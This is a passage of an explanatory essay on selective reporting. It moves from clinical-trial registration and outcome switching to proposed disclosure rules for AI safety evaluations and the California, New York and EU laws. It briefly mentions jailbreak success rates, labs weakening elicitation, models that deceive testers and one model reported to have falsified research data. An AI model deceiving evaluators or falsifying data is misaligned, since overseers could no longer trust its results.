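The main remedy is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis, method and analysis before anyone sees the data. Medicine does this through public registers. The largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under a 1997 US law, but many trials were missing from it at first. In 2004, an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. In 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months.

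Registration shows that a trial exists, but not what it found. A second US law, passed in 2007, therefore required the people responsible for many trials to post their results. They must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025). The law took years to have much effect. Its detailed regulations came into force in January 2017, and *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an independent tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, says full enforcement began with trials due to report after January 2018.

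According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025), the law's requirements also do not cover most of the 500,000 or more studies on the register, including first-stage drug trials, behavioural studies and early tests of medical devices. The law therefore allows a company to abandon a drug after an alarming first-stage trial without posting the results.

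### Heart trials before and after 2000

Heart disease trials provide striking evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

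The secondary results are the best sign that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The later trials didn't compare new treatments with tougher alternatives, since 64% used a placebo, about the same as the 60% of earlier trials that did. Industry support was also still common, with 23 of the 25 later trials receiving some. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss: ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute's own staff had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change.

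The dates in their list of trials give another reason for caution. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, when the register didn't yet exist, so nobody could have registered them there before they began. Registration may still have committed the researchers to a main outcome before they saw the results, but it can't have shaped the trials' original designs. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000.

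Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 mega-trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, a rate between the two that Kaplan and Irvin reported. Null results have also become more common in fertility trials, rising from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025, according to *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026). But the fertility figures cover very few trials, and those trials had also become much larger.

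### Antidepressants again

A better comparison follows the same kind of drug over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately in print, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, 4 of 37 negative trials (11%) were reported accurately, though this count differs slightly from the original study's.

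Journal articles exaggerated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. The percentage exaggeration fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller benefits.

Much of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone, which was tested in five of the six negative trials that never appeared in a journal. A review article that drew on the FDA's files described those five trials as "astonishingly unfavorable". Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found no bias for the two newest drugs.

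Their list also shows which trials had a public registration number. All 22 that had one were published in some form, while six of the eight others never were. This is what one would expect if registration makes trials harder to hide, but it isn't proof, because the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when hiding failures was more acceptable.

Two of the registered trials still appeared in a misleading form. Both tested desvenlafaxine and both failed, but the only article about them combined their data and reported a success. The combined result was far from significant by the planned method (*p* = 0.27), and became a success only after the authors also changed how they handled patients who dropped out. They reported the two separate failures, but not until the fifth page of the results.

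Turner, Cipriani and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in the improvement, but accept that it might have happened anyway. Antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity about hidden trials, and doctors had become more suspicious.

### Switching outcomes after registration

A register can prevent outcome switching, in which researchers report a different outcome from the one they planned, only if somebody compares the plan with the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The trials had an average of about 14 planned outcomes. If a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 will show one is 30% (1 − 0.975¹⁴). The true figure is lower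 because outcomes in the same trial tend to be correlated, but researchers who can choose among them will often find something to report.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that allow researchers to change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared changes in 58 of the 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

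The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 80% of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* raised some reasonable objections. They wrote that register entries are often vague, outdated or wrong, and that researchers sometimes discover that a planned outcome was a poor choice. They also wrote that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that they had counted every declared change as correct, and had used the register only when they couldn't find a full plan written before the trial. They thought that an entry being too vague to check should be stated in the article. For one trial they found three different sets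 of planned outcomes, in two registers and a separate plan, all from the same period.

Other objections were weaker. The *New England Journal* said it lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although its articles included an average of 2.9 undeclared new ones. It also said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. When its editors disputed the details of one case, they confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

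Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes affected any trial's conclusions, and many changes concerned only secondary outcomes. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which a typical study found a discrepancy in the main outcome in 31% of trials. In the studies that checked whether switching favoured significant results, it did so about half the time. Some switching is therefore probably carelessness rather than an attempt to mislead.

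A vague plan can make switching unnecessary. If a plan says only that researchers will measure depression after eight weeks, they can still choose the rating scale, which patients to include and how to handle dropouts. Two options for each choice give eight possible analyses, all consistent with the plan. The desvenlafaxine article shows that one such choice can help turn a failure into a success.

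### Compliance with the 2007 law

On paper, the penalties for withholding clinical trial results are severe. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) reports a maximum fine, adjusted for inflation, of $14,724 per study per day, so a sponsor that was a year late could owe about $5.4 million for each study.

The FDA has rarely gone beyond warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the agency had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned it to impose fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues estimated that the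 government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022 but hadn't, and they blamed a lack of political will.

Compliance is correspondingly poor. On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* (2026). *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials the agency analysed, but that the agency didn't say which years it had covered. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since some messages seem to have gone to sponsors who had valid reasons for delay or whose results were still in quality review, according to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* (2026).

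If 8 in every 3,000 late trials led to a full year of fines, the average fine would be about $14,000 per late trial. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods and a formal notice isn't a fine. But a company with an embarrassing result would probably withhold it even if a fine were much more likely.

An FDA spokesperson told RAPS that the messages were meant to promote voluntary compliance and that fines could follow (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, 2026). The agency later sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

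Public funders have struggled too. A 2022 government audit found that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had not ensured that all its trials complied. The agency has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations.

Even for drugs that win approval, study results take longer to post, on average, than the one-year limit allows. Kaplan (2026) found this in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, which catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some researchers avoided disclosing results by leaving finished trials marked as "ongoing" indefinitely.

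Rules have worked better when the people enforcing them could refuse researchers something they wanted. Drug companies sent the FDA their failed antidepressant trials because they needed its approval, even while the same failures stayed out of the journals. Trial registrations jumped when journal editors made them a condition of publication. But this depends on editors and regulators being willing to refuse, and Turner, Cipriani and colleagues note that many journals that officially require registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

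### Registered reports

A registered report removes the main reason to hide a null result. Researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before collecting data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the approved methods.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

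Unpublished studies alone probably can't explain a gap that large. Suppose that 44% of all psychology experiments succeed, and that null results get published a third as often as strong ones, as they did in the TESS experiments. Then 70% of published articles would report a success. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish only about one in 30 of the null results. Ordinary articles probably also contain flexible analyses that turned failures into successes, and hypotheses researchers thought of after seeing the data.

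The two groups of articles may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. *Registered Reports* explains that supporters promoted the format partly as a way to publish replications. Replications of doubtful findings are more likely to fail than tests of promising new ideas. Researchers who expect a null result also have the most to gain from a promise of publication. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

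Ordinary preregistration, in which the journal doesn't promise to publish the results, looks much less effective. Psychologists compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found nearly the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants instead of 116), so planning ahead seems to have improved the research in other ways. These percentages cover many results per study, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Scheel and colleagues. But they suggest that a plan has little effect on which results appear in print if the plan is vague, or if the authors still need an exciting result to get published.

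By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered registered reports, but few major medical journals had adopted them. The format is slow because peer review has to finish before the study can begin. That would be a serious drawback for an AI lab with only a few weeks to test a model.

### Attack papers and lab reports

Measuring selective reporting in AI safety research directly would require a full list of the studies researchers had started, like the one the FDA keeps for drugs. Labs don't publish such lists, so the likely direction of the bias is mostly inferred from incentives.

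Those incentives differ between outside researchers and labs. A paper about a new jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is much easier to publish if the jailbreak works. A lab that tests its own safeguards would usually rather report that the attack failed. In the earlier example, with a true effect of 10 points and a standard error of 5, a lab that publishes only results below 10 reports an average of 6, and outsiders who publish only results above 10 report an average of 14. Averaging the two would give the true effect only if both groups published equally often and were equally selective. With three attack papers for every lab report, the average would be 12.

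Researchers can also get very different numbers without hiding anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, notes that a jailbreak's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the answers and which defences are switched on. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a lab that allows one attempt will report that its safeguards held 95% of the time, while an outside researcher who allows 100 will report that the attack works more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Both figures are correct, but the lab has a reason to allow few attempts and the researcher has a reason to allow many.

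Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about AI benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out makes selective reporting harder to detect, although the 16% figure doesn't measure selective reporting itself. A common way to look for missing studies is to check whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, which requires knowing how precise each study was.

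The direction of the bias doesn't always depend on where researchers work. Academics who propose a new defence need attacks on it to fail, so their papers may make models look too safe. But a student who spends a month looking for deception in a model and finds none has the same reasons to abandon the project as the TESS researchers. If many students do this, the published studies will make models look more deceptive than they are.

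## Disclosure rules that would make withholding harder

A register of planned AI safety evaluations would resemble the FDA's list of drug trials, and other rules could cover results that the register would miss. Labs and evaluators already partly follow some of these rules, while others are only proposals.

### A register of planned evaluations

Before testing a model, a lab would publish an entry for each planned test, giving the model version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score it would consider alarming. If the content was hazardous, the lab would send the full plan to a government institute and publish only a short entry showing that the plan existed. The entry could include a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the plan. The string reveals nothing useful about the plan, but it would be different if even one word of the plan changed.

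A register makes it hard to drop a test unnoticed. In the earlier disclosure model, this pushes labs to publish bad news. A register also stops a lab from moving the threshold after it sees the score.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national institutes such as the UK's and the US's host a secure preregistration track for studies of "uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that people gain from using a model. Independent reviewers would check each study's method before data collection began and could send back plans that were too vague. The plans would sit in a repository with restricted access, and the institutes would also keep secure registries of results. The paper doesn't specify whether an institute could announce that a registered study had never reported results. Without that power, the public would still not know what was missing.

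They also list nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size. Four, all by Anthropic or Meta, reported only that the effect was not significant, without giving its size, so readers can't tell whether the models made no difference or the studies were too small to detect a difference.

Other proposals concern the design of the test itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a format for reporting AI evaluations that covers whether developers made a public or timestamped plan, including rules for selecting and excluding tasks, before they built the test.

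The easiest way to cheat preregistration is to run the test before registering it. A lab can test a model privately in an afternoon, whereas a drug company would have to recruit patients first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They were concerned with research that uses models to label data, where a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the desired finding appears.

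In one test, Thomas and colleagues asked models to spot AI-written text among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. Some combinations of prompt and settings led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. When the researchers tried the same combination on the next model, the false finding disappeared about 74% of the time. They then preregistered the experiment and waited for a new model. Across this task and a second one about calories, seven combinations had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them did not produce false findings on the new one.

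A lab can test its models long before releasing them, so it would have to register a test before training the version to be tested. Even then, registration might not catch deliberately weak elicitation. A prompt that tricks one model may not work on the next, but a tiny token budget would lower almost any model's score, so a lab could register one before the model exists.

### A preregistered trial with novices in a laboratory

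*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a preregistered safety study. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

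The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Hong and colleagues had named their main outcome in advance, so they had to lead with it, and they presented the rest as secondary. Without that commitment, someone could have made the results sound alarming by highlighting the last row, or reassuring by reporting only the first. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and labelled as such. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

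The null result is only weakly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety studies be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold increase. The trial's range for the main outcome is 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, which rules out a fivefold increase for these novices and these models, but not a doubling.

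The trial also shows that a plan can change and still be useful. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They disclosed the change, and they made it before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't tell which group it would help. Two coordinators had collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them.

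But preregistration didn't guarantee publication, because an advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and had to authorise it. Each of the trial's two funders had a representative on the board, and one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The board agreed to publication. If it had refused, a good register would have recorded the refusal and the reason.

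In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for biology problems solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Both results can be right, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing it. A lab could honestly cite whichever study suited it, so a register should list together all the tests that bear on the same risk.

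### A log of every run

In addition to registering the evaluations it plans, a lab would keep a log of every run. Software would automatically save each run's time, model version, settings and score, and anyone who discarded a run would have to add a reason. The public would see the number of runs, the number discarded and the reasons, while an outside evaluator or government institute could read the whole log.

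A rule requiring labs to report the result of every run, and the reason for discarding any of them, would expose a lab that repeats an alarming test until it gets a reassuring result. It would also show whether a lab checks alarming results more harshly than reassuring ones. If a lab discarded 6 of its 10 alarming runs but only 1 of its 40 reassuring ones, readers would see the pattern even if each reason sounded sensible.

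No existing standard calls for quite this much. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal and conference reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those records could include a log, but keeping a log does not disclose it to anyone.

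A lab could get round a rule that it report every test run by calling early runs "pilots" or doing them outside the logged system. The best defence is to log all use of an unreleased model, so that an inspector can look for test questions in sessions that nobody reported as tests. Staff should also record any reason for rejecting a run before they see its score, as in a blind analysis.

### Publication by a fixed date

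A publication deadline would require a lab to publish each registered result by a set date, such as 90 days after the first run, whatever the result was and whether or not the lab had released the model. This would prevent indefinite delay, whether deliberate or not. The deadline should be counted from the first run in the log, because otherwise a lab could postpone it by leaving a finished evaluation marked as "ongoing", as some researchers have done with drug trials.

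AI developers have come closest to such a rule in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It suggests that details of an exploitable weakness may be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months, but it does not require disclosure. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, but the company chooses which results to include.

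A lab could meet any deadline with a sentence as vague as OpenAI's August notice of "significant advancements" in hacking. The rule therefore also has to require at least the score, the number of runs and whether the model crossed the threshold. Labs will sometimes need more time to fix a weakness before they describe it. An outside body could grant an extension, as long as it announced the extension publicly.

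### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs should test each model with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while tests with them show how well they work.

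They illustrated this with chemistry questions that models rarely refuse, which gave a rough measure of knowledge, and with 39 dangerous requests based on those questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with only 10% to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored only 45% on knowledge. A lab that reports only one of these measures can choose the more flattering one.

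Bowen and colleagues reviewed labs' reports from around 2024 and found that few gave test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, and Meta summarised its tests for weapons risks in a single sentence. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require labs to give the full results to government bodies. AI safety institutes would then write the public summaries, so labs would no longer choose the wording.

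A lab could weaken this rule by removing the safeguards badly. Meta described some of its hacking tests as having no guardrails, but the models still refused some requests. Removing safeguards can also damage a model's abilities, so the supposedly unrestricted version may score lower than the normal one. Labs should therefore publish the refusal rate for both versions and treat the higher score as the better estimate of what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues accept that the rule also does little to address a model that deceives its testers.

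### A reporting standard

A shared checklist would make vague reports easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. They include how the testers brought out the model's abilities, how uncertain the score is and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

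The most useful criterion here is whether the lab states what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full marks, the lab must also state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. If OpenAI had done this for o3, readers would have known what score the company would have considered too dangerous.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria they counted, including the one on what would have changed the conclusion. The labs published these reports before the checklist existed, so they hadn't broken any promise.

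One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later used the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a real improvement that the easier version had hidden. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the test, so OpenAI probably didn't hide the improvement deliberately.

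ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, also asks evaluators to explain which kind of use a test represents. A test designed around ordinary users may provide little evidence about a determined attacker.

A lab can satisfy the whole checklist and still withhold its worst result, because the criteria apply only to the tests it reports. Even the criterion on the number of runs covers only the runs behind the published statistics, so a lab could run a test ten times and correctly report that its average came from the last five. The checklist also leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants. It works best with a register and a log, which would show readers which tests and runs were missing.

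### Notes of redactions and withdrawals

If a lab removed material from an evaluator's report, the evaluator would have to mark the place, give the general reason and say whether the removal affected its conclusions. SecureBio already does part of this under AEF-1, a standard it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a finding removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio discloses whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, whether it had enough access and who paid for the work.

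Withholding is harder to prevent when an evaluator leaves, or the lab sends it away, before it publishes anything. METR's project with four companies allowed this. A note when the work ends would help, but an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to write one. It would be easier to announce every evaluation at the start, with an expected date for the report. If no report appeared, readers would know to ask why, even if nobody was willing to explain.

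A lab could respond to disclosure rules by letting evaluators test a model informally before the evaluation officially starts. It could also redact an embarrassing passage as confidential, and that label would often be accurate. A second outside body could read the unredacted text and check the stated reasons for each redaction, without publishing any of the text.

### The case for publishing the evidence

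Most of these rules produce a score or a notice that something is missing. Cotra wants outside evaluators to go further and publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that evaluators would be more useful if they investigated open questions as scientists do and let readers form their own views.

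Cotra gives three reasons for public disclosure. First, AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents. These rarely include enough detail for another company to copy the methods. Second, scientists outside the companies have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Third, published evidence lets people judge whether an evaluator was careful or too friendly, which they can't easily do from a verdict alone.

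The last reason is the strongest, given how much evaluators depend on labs. METR can publish enough for a critic to find mistakes, whereas insisting on its independence wouldn't prove it. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could. Cotra also accepts that limited staff time and redactions will prevent complete openness.

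### What disclosure could cost

Published details could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information hazards, where the details are useful to an attacker, from attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a possible attack. These risks are a very good reason to withhold a model's answers to questions about weapons, but a poor reason to hide how many times a lab ran a test. News that a particular model had crossed a threshold could still attract some attention.

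Disclosure can also help rivals, and Cotra's first reason partly depends on this. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its models would help competitors make theirs safer, but competitors would also learn how far ahead the lab was if it published scores for an unreleased model. Having to publish by a fixed date would harm a lab most for models it uses only internally, whose existence may be a secret. A lab could report on those models to a government institute by the deadline and to the public later.

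The staff time that disclosure takes varies a lot. An automatic log takes little work once it exists, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists said that preregistration could cause stress and lengthen projects, but recommended it overall. Trials with people take much more time, and by the time Hong and colleagues published, their models were already old. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help people, and running a trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. That would require data from many past trials, but only one of the nine evaluations they reviewed had made its data available.

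Publication can also contaminate a test. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some questions entirely private and comparing scores on those with scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find, and gives developers only summary scores. These precautions allow a test's name, results and one example question to be published. But a lab that knew what the test covered could still train a model on similar material.

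The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to disclose may discourage labs from testing. Suppose that knowing whether a model is dangerous is worth 2 units to a lab, and that it would lose 10 units by publishing a bad result. If the lab thinks there is a 10% chance of a bad result, the expected loss is 1 unit, so it runs the test. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 3 units, so it doesn't. The lab would therefore skip the test when danger was more likely. Requiring a core set of tests would prevent this for known risks, but the requirement couldn't cover tests that nobody has thought of yet. For exploratory work, it may be better to let labs withhold results from the public for longer, provided that they log them and a government institute can read the log.

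### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail, and is meant to address several of these objections. The Frontier Model Forum's version for biology has three levels.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted governments, researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, methods and interpretation |
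| 3 | The developer and others who need to act, including governments where appropriate | Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test questions |

This is a sensible way to handle hazardous content. But under the Forum's proposal, the tier can depend on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim.

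Both ideas are reasonable, but together they would fill the public record with detailed reassuring results and vague alarming ones. A lab could also keep a result secret because it was embarrassing and claim to be acting out of caution. To prevent this, the lab should assign each part of a report to a secrecy tier when it registers the test, based on what the test contains. It could move a part to a more secret tier later, but only if it announced the change. The score and any threshold crossing should stay public in nearly every case.

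Tiers also don't guarantee that anyone independent sees the hidden material, because a lab could choose friendly researchers as its trusted network. McCaslin and colleagues handle this better, because a lab that omits sensitive details gets credit only if a third party confirms in the report that it has seen them. Bowen and colleagues propose that a government institute see everything. But if the institute relied on labs' voluntary cooperation, it would have some of METR's reasons to soften its reports.

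### An invented result, step by step

Suppose a lab's last model scored 45% on a 100-question test about troubleshooting virology experiments. The lab is about to train a new model.

1. In March, before training starts, the lab registers the test. It will run the test five times with safeguards off and average the scores, and it will treat 60% or more as crossing its threshold. A government institute receives the questions and reviews the plan. The public sees the plan without the questions.
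2. On June 1 the model scores 68% on its first run. The log saves the score, and the security staff immediately treat the model as over the threshold while their colleagues investigate.
3. An engineer finds that eight of the questions have leaked onto a public website, and proposes discarding the run. The log records the proposal and the reason, but keeps the run. The next four runs score 57%, 62%, 55% and 61%. The model gets the eight leaked questions right every time.
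4. The lab now has several ways to report the result.

| Scoring method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All five runs, as registered | 60.6% |
| Without the first run | 58.8% |
| All five runs, without the leaked questions | 57.2% |
| With safeguards on | 12% |

Only the registered method puts the model over the threshold. Without a register or a log, the lab could publish any of the other scores and defend it. Dropping the first run is the hardest to justify, because the leak affected all five runs equally. Leaving out the leaked questions is a fair correction, but a test of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither 60.6% nor 57.2% is clearly above or below the threshold. The lab publishes both scores and adds the safeguards, as its registered rule requires.

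5. An outside evaluator, whose work the lab announced in May, tests the model on similar questions that have never left its own computers. The model scores 61%, which makes the leak a less convincing explanation. The lab asks the evaluator to remove a paragraph on the topics where the model did best. The evaluator marks the gap and explains that it doesn't affect the conclusion. If the lab had ended the evaluation after seeing the 61%, readers would have known that a report was missing.
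6. By August 30, 90 days after the first run, the lab publishes all the scores, the number of runs and the dispute about the leak, even if it has decided not to release the model. The institute gets the transcripts.

The lab could still have protected itself in March by setting the threshold at 75%, and only a reviewer who knew the subject well would have objected. It could also publish nothing by August 30. Everyone would see the overdue entry in the register, but penalizing the lab would require a law or a contract.

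## What the law requires and who is protected for speaking up

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess the worst risks from their models and disclose some of the results. None of these laws requires a lab to register its tests in advance or log every run. A lab that repeated an alarming test and published only the last, reassuring result could therefore comply with most of the rules. Its main legal risk would be a court finding its account misleading.

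California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
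| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results for the public | Summary at release | Summary at release | No general duty |
| Evaluation results for the government | Summary on internal use, usually every three months | Summary on internal use, usually every three months | Full documentation on request |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
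| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish, in a system card if they choose, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text of the law.

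The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Many alignment evaluation results fall outside this definition. For example, Apollo's finding that Astra occasionally falsified research data is probably not a catastrophic risk by itself, so OpenAI could have left it out without breaking SB 53.

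A lab also has no duty to publish until it releases the model. Lending the model to outside evaluators or using it inside the company doesn't count as a release. The lab sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses. The public has no right to see these summaries.

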